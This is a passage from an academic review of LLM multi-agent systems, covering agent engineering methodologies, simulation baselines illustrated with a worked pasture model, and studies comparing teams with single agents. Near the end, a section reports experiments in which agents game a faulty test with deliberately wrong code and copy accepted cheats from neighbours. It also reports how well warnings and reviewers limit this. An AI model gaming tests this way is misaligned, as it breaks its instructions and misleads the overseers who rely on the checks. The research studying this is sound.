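Beheshti, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Service-Oriented Computing*, describe LLM agents at work in companies, customer service and public administration, and call the design of current agent systems overwhelmingly ad hoc. They write that developers describe what an agent can do in informal, non-binding terms, have no established way to manage versions of an agent, and rarely monitor quality across a chain of agents. Bernon and colleagues made much the same complaint about applications of the late 1990s. *Agentic Service-Oriented Computing* is a manifesto for a new research field, which gives Beheshti and colleagues a reason to stress the gaps, but the research literature is uneven in a similar way.

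*Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews 355 papers and sorts their contributions into requirements, design, implementation, testing and maintenance. Testing has the largest share and requirements the smallest. Controlled evaluations are common, but evidence from real engineering work or long-term operation is more limited, so researchers can produce many tests without establishing whether an agent still works well after a year of changes to its model and tools.

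In practice, specification often starts with a task. Ge and colleagues find a common pattern in guidance from Anthropic, Microsoft and LangChain: choose a use case, build an agent for it, and improve the agent through evaluation and feedback. Anthropic's 2024 guide recommends trying a single call to the model first. If that is not enough, the developer can set a sequence of steps in advance or let an agent choose its own, and then judge the result by the outcome, the delay and the cost. Ge and colleagues object that this pattern does not explain how to turn a task into requirements that someone can check. For example, the task "Answer customers' questions about deliveries" does not specify whether the agent may promise a refund.

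Without such requirements, a developer can test whether the agent completed the task but has no agreed standard for judging the steps it took. The developer also needs to repeat tests because the same agent may take different steps each time. A change to a prompt, a model or a tool can break behaviour that passed earlier tests.

Anthropic's research system, in which a lead agent sends other agents to search in parallel, shows what maintenance involves. According to Ge and colleagues, users complained that it missed information that was easy to find. Until the developers recorded each run in detail, they could not tell whether the agents had written poor queries, chosen poor sources or used tools that failed. Updates were also difficult because some agents were always partway through a job, so the team ran the old and new versions side by side and moved users over gradually. The older methods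 in the table offer little help with such problems, apart from limited support for maintenance in INGENIAS.

Developers of LLM agents show little sign of following those methods. The three companies' guidance typically starts with a use case and an agent, whereas Tropos starts with stakeholders and Gaia with roles. Beheshti and colleagues acknowledge BDI and multi-agent systems as forerunners, but take their main engineering lessons, such as published contracts, monitoring and version management, from web services. Individual ideas and languages have seen more use. MetaGPT gives its agents organisational roles, and Collier and colleagues call LLMs from an AgentSpeak-style language, but neither requires a designer to follow a complete methodology.

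Requirements are the most promising place to try an older method, because they are the least studied stage for LLM agents and Gómez-Sanz and Fuentes-Fernández consider Tropos a reference for requirements well beyond agent research. To draw a Tropos diagram, a team would have to ask who wants customers to receive refunds and who has to approve those refunds. Researchers could then build one agent from the diagram and another from an ordinary task description, and count how often each promises a refund it has no authority to give.

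## The viewpoints as a conceptual baseline for simulation models

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether ten herders will overgraze a pasture they share. The researcher could build an agent-based model, a simulation that derives the behaviour of a whole from the actions of individual agents, but must first decide what the model consists of. The herders are presumably agents, but the cows could be agents too, or just a number attached to each herder. If the village limits how many cows each herder can keep, the model could include that limit from the start or leave the herders to arrive at one.

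Together, such decisions form the model's conceptual baseline. Gürcan wants modellers to use this baseline to analyse a model as well as to develop it, and the pasture example shows why. Every simulated herder might end up with one cow whether or not the model sets a limit, but this result is a finding only if there is no limit. Otherwise, it just confirms that the program works.

A baseline is also useful when one person designs the model and another programs it. *Interaction Biases in Multi-Agent Simulations* (Kubera, Mathieu and Picault) describes simulation as joint work between subject specialists, who build the model, and computer scientists, who implement it. The model may leave out information that the programmers need, such as whether herders can see each other's cows. A programmer who has to guess may not realise that the result depends on the guess.

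### What ODD leaves open

Many modellers describe their work with the ODD protocol (Overview, Design concepts, Details), which began in ecology in 2006. It is meant to let others rebuild a model without seeing the code. *The ODD Protocol for Describing Agent-Based and Other Simulation Models* (Grimm, Railsback and colleagues, 2020) sets out its seven elements. The description starts with the model's purpose and the real-world patterns by which to judge it. It then lists the entities and their variables, and explains which entity does what and when. The fourth element covers eleven design concepts, and the last three give the starting values, the input data and the details of each process.

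An ODD description lists a model's entities, but ODD does not determine which ones to include. A modeller who represents every cow as an agent and one who only counts cows can both write a complete description. Grimm and colleagues offer the motto "Describe what the program does, not what you think the model does". They find that many modellers instead describe their mental picture of what the model is about, and so leave out details that others need. A conceptual baseline is meant to cover that mental picture.

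Researchers now use ODD to design models as well as to describe them, because its design concepts work as a checklist. Grimm and colleagues also recommend choosing entities so that the model could reproduce the observed patterns. If neighbouring herders tend to own herds of similar size, for example, the model has to represent who lives next to whom. Modellers can find a baseline this way without an engineering methodology.

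Rebuilding a model from a prose description remains difficult. *VISA* (He, 2026) reviews attempts to do so and finds that the rebuilt versions often differed because of scheduling, the order in which agents act. None of the four viewpoints covers scheduling, so a baseline built from them needs a separate entry for it. The paper's own protocol replaces most of the prose with eight tables, including one for the schedule, and has nineteen rules for checking that the tables agree. The paper also uses these tables to rebuild two models in a different programming language. The tables cover agents, what they sense and how they decide, but none is for groups or norms.

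He also mentions MR POTATOHEAD, a design pattern that divides models into agents, environment, rules and interactions. It is closer to a baseline than ODD is. Three of its four parts match the agent, environment and interaction viewpoints, but it has no separate part for organisation.

### Gürcan's case for organisations

Gürcan's 2024 argument has five steps:

1. Researchers who put LLMs into social simulations had found practical solutions but had no well-defined baseline, which a general method would need.
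2. Methodologies for engineering multi-agent systems can supply one.
3. Each of these methodologies puts one of the four viewpoints first.
4. The organisation-oriented approach suits social systems best. People in a society hold positions governed by norms, and an LLM can play a part, so roles fit both.
5. A good tool for LLM simulations should therefore support an organisation-oriented baseline, with "social agents" that play one or more predefined characters.

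The paper gives arguments for these steps but no experiments. Gürcan writes that the fit between existing organisation-oriented architectures and LLM simulations is "yet to be studied".

The first and third steps are reasonable. The argument depends mostly on the fourth, which uses "role" to mean both a position in an organisation and a character, a particular person. "Warden of the pasture" is a position, while "a stubborn widow of sixty who distrusts the council" is a character who could be the warden or a herder. Language models are good at playing characters, but this does not show that they will carry out the duties of a position, such as the warden's duty to check the herders' cows.

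The role a prompt gives an LLM can decide a simulation's result. In *ODD+LLM*, Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026) rebuilt a published game in which 24 LLM agents repeatedly choose between two letters, M and Q, and score points when they match their partner. The original study's prompt asked the model to predict a player's choice as an outside observer. With that prompt, 35 per cent of the rebuilt runs settled on M. When the prompt addressed the model as the player, all 20 runs settled on M, and they did so three times as fast. With six other changes, such as a different layout for the agent's memory, between 30 and 55 per cent of runs settled on M, differences that are within random variation.

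Downes and colleagues used a different model from the original study, so the result shows only how sensitive their own version is. It still matters for Gürcan's proposal because a modeller who defines agents as players of characters would naturally write the second kind of prompt, while the published study used the first. The baseline should therefore state whether the LLM is the herder or an observer who predicts what the herder will do.

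Downes and colleagues propose five additions to ODD for recording such choices, covering the agent's architecture, its identity, the model's settings, each call to the model, and validation. None is for the organisation, so a village's one-cow limit would appear in the record as a sentence in a prompt, with nothing to mark it as a norm. Downes and colleagues also examined 28 published LLM simulations and found that 77 per cent of the details about how prompts are built and answers processed were not fully determined. The figure is approximate because one person did the coding.

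### Organisations or interactions first

Ferber and colleagues also favour organisations for simulation. They distinguish an organisational structure, which persists when members come and go, from a concrete organisation, which is that structure filled with particular agents. This distinction lets a researcher keep the village's positions and rules, replace the herders with greedier ones, and see which results depend on the rules and which on the herders.

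The objection that agent-centred systems are hard to predict makes sense for a system that runs a warehouse, but researchers often simulate a society because they cannot predict what will emerge.

*IODA*, the paper on the interaction-oriented method from Lille, starts from this difference. Engineering methodologies begin with the functions that a system has to perform and divide them among agents, so the organisation and the communication between agents come first. Simulations are used to study emergent phenomena, which arise from the interactions of entities with each other and with their environment. This is an objection to Gürcan's second step as well as the fourth, because it implies that a methodology for building warehouses may be a poor source of concepts for studying villages. It also suggests that a modeller who specifies the organisation in advance may build the result into the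 model and then mistake it for a finding.

In *Towards an interaction-based design of behaviors*, Mathieu and Picault had earlier explained how starting from interactions affects the code. Programmers usually write an agent's behaviour inside the agent. Mathieu and Picault write interactions separately from agents, often in a generic form. In the pasture model, "graze" would be an interaction between an animal and a patch of grass, and a researcher who adds goats could reuse it.

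### One pasture, two models

The two starting points lead to different models of the same pasture. Suppose it can hold at most 100 tonnes of grass and starts with 80. Each season, the grass grows first, and then every cow eats one tonne:

growth = 0.5 × grass × (1 − grass / 100)

In the first season, 8 tonnes grow. Growth peaks at 12.5 tonnes a season, when the pasture is half full, so the pasture can feed 12 cows indefinitely but not 13.

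A modeller who starts from the organisation defines two roles, herder and warden. A norm allows each of the ten herders one cow, and the warden removes any second cow at once.

A modeller who starts from interactions leaves out the warden and the limit. The herders live in a ring around the pasture, so each has two neighbours. One herder begins with two cows. Each season, any herder who saw a neighbour with more cows the season before buys another.

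| Season | Cows, with a warden | Grass left (tonnes) | Cows, with copying | Grass left (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 78 | 11 | 77 |
| 3 | 10 | 76 | 15 | 68 |
| 6 | 10 | 74 | 20 | 47 |
| 9 | 10 | 73 | 20 | 22 |
| 11 | 10 | 73 | 20 | 0 |

Villages don't necessarily need wardens. Suppose each herder instead adopts the most common herd size among their own herd and those of their two neighbours. The herder with two cows then gives one up after the first season, and the grass settles at about 72 tonnes, just as it does under the warden. Keeping one cow becomes the village's custom, even though no rule in the program requires it.

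The two models rest on different assumptions and need different evidence:

| | Starting from the organisation | Starting from interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | The positions, the limit and the warden's powers | Who sees whom, and how herders respond |
| Left open | Who fills the positions and how well they comply | Herd sizes, and whether a limit arises |
| Evidence needed | The village's rules and the warden's records | What herders do when a neighbour buys a cow |
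| A question it can answer | How many illegal cows can the warden miss? | Would the herders restrain themselves without a warden? |

The answer to the first question is two, because with 12 cows the grass settles at 60 tonnes and with 13 it eventually runs out. The second question can't be answered with the organisation model, which assumes the restraint that the question is about. IODA's objection is therefore sound for studies of how customs, rumours or panics begin.

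But the interaction model also reflects the modeller's assumptions, because its result depends entirely on the rule the modeller chose for how herders respond to their neighbours. If the real village has had a paid warden for a century, leaving the warden out is a mistake. Gürcan's preference for organisations seems best justified for settings such as schools and hospitals, where the positions exist before the people arrive and researchers can look up the rules.

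The interaction model also shows why a baseline has to cover scheduling: the description "herders copy their neighbours" fits two versions of the model that give different results. In the table, all the herders decide at the same time, and the second cow takes five seasons to spread round the ring. If they decide one after another, each can copy a neighbour who bought a cow minutes earlier, and all ten have two cows by the second season.

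Both models treat the grass as a single store that every cow can reach. This assumption about the environment could matter more than the warden or the copying rule, and improving the warden or changing the rule would not reveal its effect. Suppose instead that the only well is at one end, so the cows can't graze the far half. The near half holds up to 50 tonnes, starts with 40 and regrows in the same way. Ten cows then eat it bare in the ninth season, although every herder obeys the limit and the far half is full of grass.

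Ecologists have good reason to start from the environment in such cases, because where food is and how fast it grows back can limit what any behaviour achieves. ODD reflects its origins in ecology. Its examples of entities include spatial units as well as agents, and authors have to state how large an area the model covers and how finely it is divided. A modeller who starts from roles has no similar prompt to ask about the well.

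### What became of the proposal

Gürcan, Falck and colleagues (2025) later applied the idea in *Towards an LLM-powered Social Digital Twinning Platform*, which presents the Social Digital Twinner, a tool for simulating Norwegian communities. The tool uses AGR, the model of agents, groups and roles, but with groups renamed "environments". These include both maps on which agents have positions and networks that connect agents. Merging the environment and organisation viewpoints keeps the software simple but makes it harder to represent people who meet in the same street and belong to no common group.

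Buildings are agents in this tool, and they play roles such as school or residence. This lets users select a school on the map and ask how many pupils it has. A designer who separates agents from artefacts would object that a school building has no goals.

The demonstration concerns school dropouts in the town of Kragerø. A student who misses more than ten school days in a row counts as a dropout, and for the purpose of the demonstration all students in rural areas drop out. The LLM only lets users talk to the agents, while the agents communicate with each other through conventional messages. Gürcan and colleagues state that they have not yet formally evaluated their methods.

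The tool therefore shows that programmers can build a simulator on an organisation-oriented baseline, but it doesn't test whether LLM agents behave more realistically when they have roles. The conversations also need careful interpretation, because the LLM's explanations may not match what caused an agent's behaviour. If a user asks a student why she dropped out, the LLM composes an answer from her profile and surroundings, but she actually dropped out because the demonstration makes every rural student do so. Gürcan's 2024 paper warns that scientists who treat such tools as collaborators may overestimate how much they understand, as they might if they accepted a plausible answer from this student.

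There is little sign that other builders of LLM simulations have tested the proposal. *EconSimulacra* (2026), which describes a platform for simulating economies, cites Gürcan's paper, but citing it does not test the proposal. *Can LLM Agents Sustain Long-Horizon Organizational Dynamics?* (2026) presents TaskWeave, a simulator of organisations at work, and judges its realism mainly by whether it shows meaningful organisational behaviour, and less by whether it reproduces a real firm. The more of the organisation a modeller specifies in advance, the easier that standard is to meet. Comparing the simulation with a real firm's records would be a harder test, though firms rarely share such records with researchers.

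Social theory is another possible source for a baseline. *From Blueprint to Reality* (2026) builds a society of LLM agents on Robert Putnam's theory of social capital, with mechanisms for changing social networks, growing or shrinking trust, and spreading norms. Social scientists already debate these concepts and try to measure them, so they could criticise the model in their own terms. Trust has no obvious place among the four viewpoints. In the pasture model, each herder might keep a number for its trust in each neighbour and lower it after each broken promise. The viewpoints would help a programmer decide where to store that number, but the programmer would need a theory of trust to decide how fast it should fall.

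## How LLM agent systems fare from the four viewpoints

Most LLM agent systems are built to do work, such as repairing software or answering customers, and few of their developers draw on the research that introduced the term "multi-agent system". In *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark*, La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2025), including Michael Wooldridge, who helped design Gaia, argue that many of these systems lack the properties the term implies. They criticise the agents' social behaviour, environments and coordination, and how researchers describe the behaviour of the whole system. Much of their evidence comes from models of 2023 and 2024, so each criticism needs checking against newer results.

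### Social behaviour from a script

La Malfa and colleagues use a definition in which an intelligent agent reacts to its surroundings, takes the initiative, and cooperates or competes with other agents. They accept that LLM agents can do the first two but doubt that they are social, because companies train each model alone to answer users' requests, and developers add cooperation afterwards through prompts and fixed workflows. If robot 1 is carrying an urgent box and gets stuck behind a carton, a social robot 2 would see that the delivery is at risk and offer to take over, while a scripted one would wait for the orchestrator, the agent or program that directs the others, to give it the job.

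Some systems that developers call teams are better described as ensembles. Several copies of a model answer the same question separately, and a program picks the most common answer. This can raise accuracy, but the copies never cooperate, negotiate or rely on each other.

La Malfa and colleagues want companies to train models together on tasks that require cooperation and competition. They support this partly with tests from 2023, in which models failed to work out what others believed or wanted. Those tests are weak evidence about the models of late 2026, but newer work also supports their case. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, presented at ICML 2026, eight models were explicitly told to help each other and gave up almost nothing by helping, yet a model's capability did not predict how well it cooperated. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, the best coding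 agents lose nearly half their capability when two of them share a job.

Joint training is one remedy, but a designer can also add a protocol or a reward without retraining the models. In the ICML experiments, explicit protocols roughly doubled the performance of models that lacked the skill to coordinate, and small rewards for sharing helped models that had the skill but didn't use it.

### Environments made of text

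La Malfa and colleagues also examined the environments in about 110 papers from 2023 to April 2025. In most of these papers, agents see only part of the environment, which changes in discrete steps and responds to each action in a fixed way. The vast majority represent the environment as text.

Text is convenient for an LLM, but it takes up space in the model's input, and two agents may read the same sentence differently. Text also excludes other kinds of agent. For example, a robot running Jason can't use a stock list that exists only as sentences in a conversation, but the robot and an LLM agent could both use one built as an artefact.

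The survey covers only papers that present benchmarks and evaluations, so it is a better guide to how researchers tested agents than to how companies used them. Tools have also become more common since the survey. The agents in the 2026 experiments below operate databases, read and write files, and run tests, so text is only one part of their environment. La Malfa and colleagues themselves mention the counterargument that better memory and fewer invented facts will solve some of the problems with text.

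Their point about predictability is less likely to become outdated. Most of the papers assume a deterministic environment, where the same action in the same state always has the same result. La Malfa and colleagues argue that no environment with LLMs in it can be fully deterministic, because a model may give different outputs for the same input even on its most predictable settings. This is true of the environment in the older sense, which includes the other agents. But the part of the environment that engineers build can still follow fixed rules, as the job terminals that check batteries do.

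### Taking turns and talking

In a warehouse, new orders arrive while robots are still busy with old ones. A program running there has to queue messages or tell the sender to wait. La Malfa and colleagues find that LLM agents mostly avoid the problem by working in a fixed sequence, or in parallel without affecting each other. They identified only 22 works that model or discuss agents acting at their own pace, while one public list of the literature has more than 1,400 papers. AutoGen, a popular framework, supports such agents, but the developer has to program this behaviour separately for each action and event.

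This criticism still applies to much of the research. Several of the 2026 experiments below run in rounds, with every agent waiting for the others to finish. Rounds make an experiment easier to control, but they hide faults that would appear in a running warehouse, such as an award sent while the bidder's withdrawal is still in transit.

La Malfa and colleagues also consider natural language too inefficient and ambiguous to be the standard way for agents to communicate. They recommend structured messages in the style of KQML for everything a routine can handle.

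*The Collaboration Gap* (2025) takes the opposite view for open settings, where agents from many sources meet. It argues that fixed protocols are too rigid for the variety of situations there, so agents will probably need to work out how to communicate as they go. LLM agents can already resolve some misunderstandings without predefined terms. Two that disagree about what "delivered" means can ask each other, whereas two FIPA agents would need a programmer to define the term.

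The two sides differ less than they seem to, because La Malfa and colleagues cite with approval a proposal to reserve natural language for first contact and errors. Under that proposal, how much structure a system needs depends on how often something unexpected happens. A warehouse that records a hundred picks for every leaking carton would benefit a lot from using a fixed format for the picks and sentences for the carton, while agents that negotiate unusual purchases all day would benefit much less.

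### Emergence without measurements

La Malfa and colleagues also looked at more than 60 papers that mention emergent behaviour in systems of LLM agents and found that only a few define a way to measure it. Most researchers let the system run and then described whatever seemed interesting. In a well-known 2023 simulation by Park and colleagues, for example, nudging one agent led others into complex joint behaviour.

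Without a comparison, readers can't tell whether the interaction between agents caused the behaviour. A single model asked to describe a small town might have written much the same story. La Malfa and colleagues consider the reply that biologists studying flocks and economists studying market crashes also start from observation. This is a good defence of a first report, but a claim about causes needs a second run without the interaction.

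### The missing viewpoint

La Malfa and colleagues have no heading for organisation, although Gaia treats a whole system as an organisation. Still, some of the faults they describe look organisational. In CAMEL, a 2023 system in which two LLMs prompt each other through a task, the agents sometimes swapped roles, repeated instructions or exchanged messages endlessly. La Malfa and colleagues attribute this to an overreliance on natural language. A missing organisation is at least as good an explanation, because only the prompt held each agent to its role. If the software had recorded which agent was in charge, it could have rejected instructions from the other one, just as the MOISE+ football simulator stops a back from also becoming goalkeeper.

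Cemri and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, looked for the causes of failure in execution traces, which are logs of what the agents wrote and did. The current version covers more than 1,600 traces from seven frameworks, including MetaGPT and ChatDev. It distinguishes 14 kinds of failure in three groups, which cut across the four viewpoints:

| Group | Examples | Viewpoints mainly involved |
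|---|---|---|
| System design | Unclear roles, ambiguous specifications, missing constraints | Organisation, agent |
| Misalignment between agents | Broken communication, conflicting objectives, different records of the current state | Interaction, environment |
| Verification | Missing or inadequate checks on results | Organisation |

If two agents both act as the reviewer, better messages will not settle which has the final say. Cemri and colleagues conclude that better system design could prevent many failures, but that simple fixes won't be enough.

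The study covered GPT-4, Claude 3, Qwen2.5 and CodeLlama, all far behind the models of late 2026. Its list of failures will probably stay relevant longer than any count of how often each one occurs. A stronger model may interpret an ambiguous specification correctly, but it still cannot determine which of two conflicting objectives its owner prefers.

### When one agent is enough

Logs of failed teams do not show whether a single agent would have succeeded. Many direct comparisons between teams and single agents are unreliable because the team also had more tools or computing time. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) kept the prompts, tools and computing budget the same and varied only the model and the form of coordination. It tested 260 combinations of nine models, six benchmarks and five designs.

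One design used a single agent. In the independent design, several agents worked separately and a program joined their answers without comparing them. In the centralised design, an orchestrator assigned the work and reviewed it. In the decentralised design, all the agents debated with each other. The hybrid design had an orchestrator but also allowed some direct exchanges between the other agents. The designs differ in interaction, because they determine who can message whom, and in organisation, because an orchestrator has authority over the other agents.

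The table shows the average percentage of tasks that each design completed:

| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9 | 63.1 (centralised) | About 55 (independent) |
| Web research | 31.8 | 34.7 (decentralised) | About 21 (independent) |
| Office tasks | 62.9 | 66.4 (decentralised) | About 56 (independent) |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4 | 35.0 (independent) | 27.8 (centralised) |
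| Software repair | 52.2 | 51.1 (hybrid) | 44.4 (independent) |
| Planning in a Minecraft world | 56.8 | 34.6 (hybrid) | 17.0 (independent) |

The financial tasks split easily into parts. One agent could read the news about a company while others studied its official filings and operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings. A single agent had to do this work one step at a time and searched less widely. The planning tasks did not split this way. To craft a stone wall, an agent looks up the recipe, moves six blocks into place and crafts the wall. The team assigned one agent to find the recipe and another to check the inventory, although the recipe took no time to find and every agent could already see the inventory.

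Kim and colleagues also derived a rule of thumb: extra agents stop helping once a single agent completes about 45 per cent of the tasks. The averages in the table fit this rule for five of the six benchmarks. The exception is office tasks, where a single agent completed 62.9 per cent and the best team still did slightly better. The figure of 45 per cent comes from a regression, in which adding agents has a small positive effect that shrinks as the single agent's score rises. The two cancel out at:

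0.040 / 0.236 = 0.17

Kim and colleagues convert the crossing point from standardised units to a score of about 45 per cent. But the estimate of 0.040 is very uncertain (confidence interval −0.074 to 0.155), so the true crossing point could be well above or below 45 per cent.

The version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), treats the threshold as a practical rule for choosing a design, not a universal principle. Kim and colleagues report that the threshold correctly predicted the effect of teamwork in 94 per cent of validation cases. The test was not fully independent, because those cases came from two of the six benchmarks used in the regression.

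They also report that the independent design amplified errors 17.2 times and the centralised design 4.4 times. These figures estimate, from the text in the logs, how much extra work coordination failures caused. Measured by the share of tasks that failed, the amplification was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times.

Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested the rule in conversations with customers, which Kim and colleagues had not covered. An LLM played the customer of an airline, a shop or a phone company, and the agents had to follow a written policy. Yang and Shi compared a single agent with a team in which an orchestrator talked to the customer, a second agent operated the database and a third gave advice about the policy. All the agents ran on the same model, and the team had a limit on how much text it could generate.

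The single agent outperformed the team in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and company that passed basic checks, and tied in the other. In the main analysis, the team scored 28 percentage points lower on average. In the two combinations where the rule predicted a gain, the team lost by 13 and 22 points. Without the limit, the team at best matched the single agent, while using 5.5 times as many tokens.

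However, Yang and Shi disclose a design fault in the team. The orchestrator planned without descriptions of the database tools, which only the database agent had. Of the orders it received to change the database, the database agent carried out only about a quarter exactly as written. This resembles the robot that had a plan for `deliver_box` when the organisation asked for `box_at_dock`. Yang and Shi built a corrected version but did not repeat the full comparison with it, so some of the loss may come from this fault rather than from teamwork itself. The choice of model for the simulated customer also affected the results. When a different model played the customer in the combination that had ended in a tie, the team did 10 points better than the single agent.

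Another reason for caution is that Kim and colleagues used models from 2025 and earlier, and Yang and Shi mostly used small, cheap ones. If the threshold holds for stronger models, fewer of today's tasks will benefit from a team, because a single agent will complete more of them. But people also give stronger models harder tasks, on which a single agent may again fall below the threshold. A developer could reasonably start with one agent, add others when the work splits into parts that can run in parallel, and then compare both versions at the same cost.

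### Who is in the team and how it works

*Toward an Organizational Science of Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework that separates the members of a team from the procedure that combines their work. A developer describes the organisation in a file that lists the roles, the model behind each role, how members coordinate and who is accountable for the result. The developer then picks a procedure, such as voting or debate. Any organisation can run with any procedure, so a researcher can change one and keep the other.

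No procedure clearly beat the best single model on any of five benchmarks. On school mathematics problems, the best procedures got nine out of ten right, as did the best single model. On questions that require facts from several documents, the best procedure scored 0.54 and the best single model 0.53. On the other three benchmarks, the best single model already had a perfect score. But the best single model differed between benchmarks, and a developer may not know in advance which one to pick.

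Chen and colleagues then varied the organisation and kept the procedure the same. With voting, teams with three different organisations solved five, six and seven of ten mathematics problems. With debate, they solved seven, eight and nine. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that the organisation matters in its own right. This is doubtful, because when they ran teams that were identical in every way that could affect the result, the scores in a single run still differed by 0.17 on average, or nearly two problems in ten.

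A more careful experiment moved only the label "accountable" from the team's chair to the critic. With voting and debate, the software never reads this label, and moving it made no difference beyond noise. In another procedure, the accountable agent writes the final answer, and moving the label to the critic raised the score on the document questions by about 0.08, with a rise in all three repetitions. The score rose because a different model wrote the answer, so the effect could reverse with other models.

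These results come from sets of ten questions, so the effect sizes are rough. The mechanism is more convincing because it follows from the code. A role changes what a team does when the software gives the role's holder some power, such as writing the final answer. Only adding "you are accountable" to a prompt is unlikely to do much.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) distinguishes the information available to agents, the agents, and a coordination layer between the two. This layer specifies who can message whom and when, who decides, how answers are combined, when the work stops and what happens if an agent fails. It therefore describes interaction and organisation together.

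They tested five forms of coordination on 100 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events. Every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 with the same tools and no web search, and all the questions resolved after the model's training data ended. The error for each question is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. A forecast of 70 per cent has an error of 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Always forecasting 50 per cent gives an average error of 0.25.

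| Form of coordination | Average error | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Research, analysis and forecast in sequence | 0.153 | $0.36 |
| Three separate forecasts, averaged | 0.159 | $0.10 |
| A planner with specialists | 0.162 | $0.31 |
| Two rounds of debate | 0.170 | $0.23 |
| Discussion until the agents agree | 0.181 | $0.10 |

The market's own prices had an error of 0.152, so none of the five forms beat them. After correction for the number of comparisons, no difference between any two forms was statistically significant. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov estimate that about 500 questions would be enough to confirm that discussion until agreement does worse than the others. That result would be plausible, because agents that have to agree may settle on an early guess and lose the benefit of independent opinions.

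The teams differed more clearly in cost than in error. The planner with specialists cost about three times as much as averaging and was no more accurate. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov deliberately let each form use as much computing as it needed, which shows what it costs to run. Kim and colleagues instead gave every design the same budget, to show how well each one uses a fixed amount. The forecasting experiment did not test a single agent working alone, so it can't show whether any of these teams was worth using instead of one.

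### What neighbours do

An agent's position in a network can affect whether it follows rules. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade code aimed at particular tests and told agents to report a task they could not complete. An agent counted as cheating if its code produced the wrong answer just to pass the test.

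For the largest experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the code that its six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 others always submitted honest code. When the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of the other 191 agents that cheated rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted agent first cheated to 30 per cent three rounds later. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

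Vaid also compared clustered networks, in which an agent's neighbours were also neighbours of each other, with networks whose links were random. Cheating reached 26 per cent of agents in the clustered networks and 34 per cent in the random ones. It might spread further through random links because each new cheater reaches agents who have not yet seen it, but the experiment was too small to confirm the difference.

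The gap between 44 and 2 per cent probably overstates the influence of neighbours. Some problems may be easier to cheat on, which would produce both more cheating neighbours and more cheating. Vaid's smaller experiments avoid this difficulty by planting a cheat in a team's shared record and changing one thing at a time. When the record contained one accepted cheat instead of none, the share of cheats rose from 44 to 96 per cent with GPT-5.6 Luna and from 9 to 86 per cent with GPT-4.1. These experiments measure an effect of interaction against a control, as La Malfa and colleagues had asked researchers to do.

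The record is part of the environment, but the label "accepted" also affects the organisation, because it shows which conduct the system rewards. Adding one sentence, which stated that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, raised the number of agents that cheated while working alone from 4 of 68 to 30 of 68. The written norm forbade cheating, but the automatic check let it through, and many agents did what the check allowed.

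Warnings from honest agents worked best before the system had accepted a cheat. In the networks, warnings held cheating to 12 per cent after three rounds, compared with 30 per cent without them. In small teams, 20 per cent of agents cheated after a warning if the cheat they saw had no label, but 82 per cent did if it was labelled "accepted". A designer could therefore withhold the "accepted" label until the code has passed hidden tests, as Vaid suggests.

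Agents did not always carry cheating over to new problems. Those that had seen an accepted cheat and then got a new problem in the same conversation cheated in 70 per cent of cases, compared with 32 per cent for agents that had not seen one. Fresh agents given only the first agent's notes cheated in 39 per cent of cases. In the networks, none of the 3,055 submissions for a second problem was a cheat. Starting each job with a fresh agent might therefore limit the spread of cheating, though it would also discard useful experience.

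All the networks ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so the results may not hold for other models or for work such as dispatching orders. When Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in the smaller experiments, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This does not show that newer or more capable models are immune. Vaid notes that in another 2026 study, by Hu and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

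Reviewing submissions also gave only limited protection. Vaid had an AI reviewer read each submission, and it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But the rejected code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw it there went on to cheat. Every honest solution failed the faulty test, so agents could still learn from the rejected code how to pass it. Deleting the rejected code might prevent this, but Vaid has not tested it.

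## Specifying an LLM agent society with the four viewpoints

Developers build LLM agent societies either to get work done or to simulate people. The starting point was Generative Agents, a 2023 simulation by Park and colleagues. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) recounts that its 25 agents lived in a virtual town called Smallville. Later simulations are much larger. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), AgentSociety (2025) has more than 10,000 agents that travel, work and shop in a realistic city, and OASIS supports up to a million. OASIS can run at this scale because it calls an LLM for only some of the agents' actions. Its agents spread true and false information, polarised into groups and showed herd behaviour. But training data describe such behaviour at length, so the agents may have been recalling it instead of producing it through their interactions.

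The largest recent example of a society built for work comes from Anthropic. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) reports that 1,000 agents with general tools and a shared database reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, one in which a computer can check every step. Dozens of agents had written the first complete version, which Anthropic published in September 2026.

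A proof passes or fails the check regardless of whether the agents worked the way mathematicians do, but a simulation has to resemble people. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) therefore compares agent societies with human behaviour. A simulated town council that divides money more fairly than any real council would be a poor simulation. The purpose also affects what goes into an agent. TaskWeave, which simulates organisations at work, gives each agent a name, an email address and an education in its role prompts, as well as goals, responsibilities and constraints. An agent that only has to do a job usually doesn't need the education.

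### A budget for eighteen research groups

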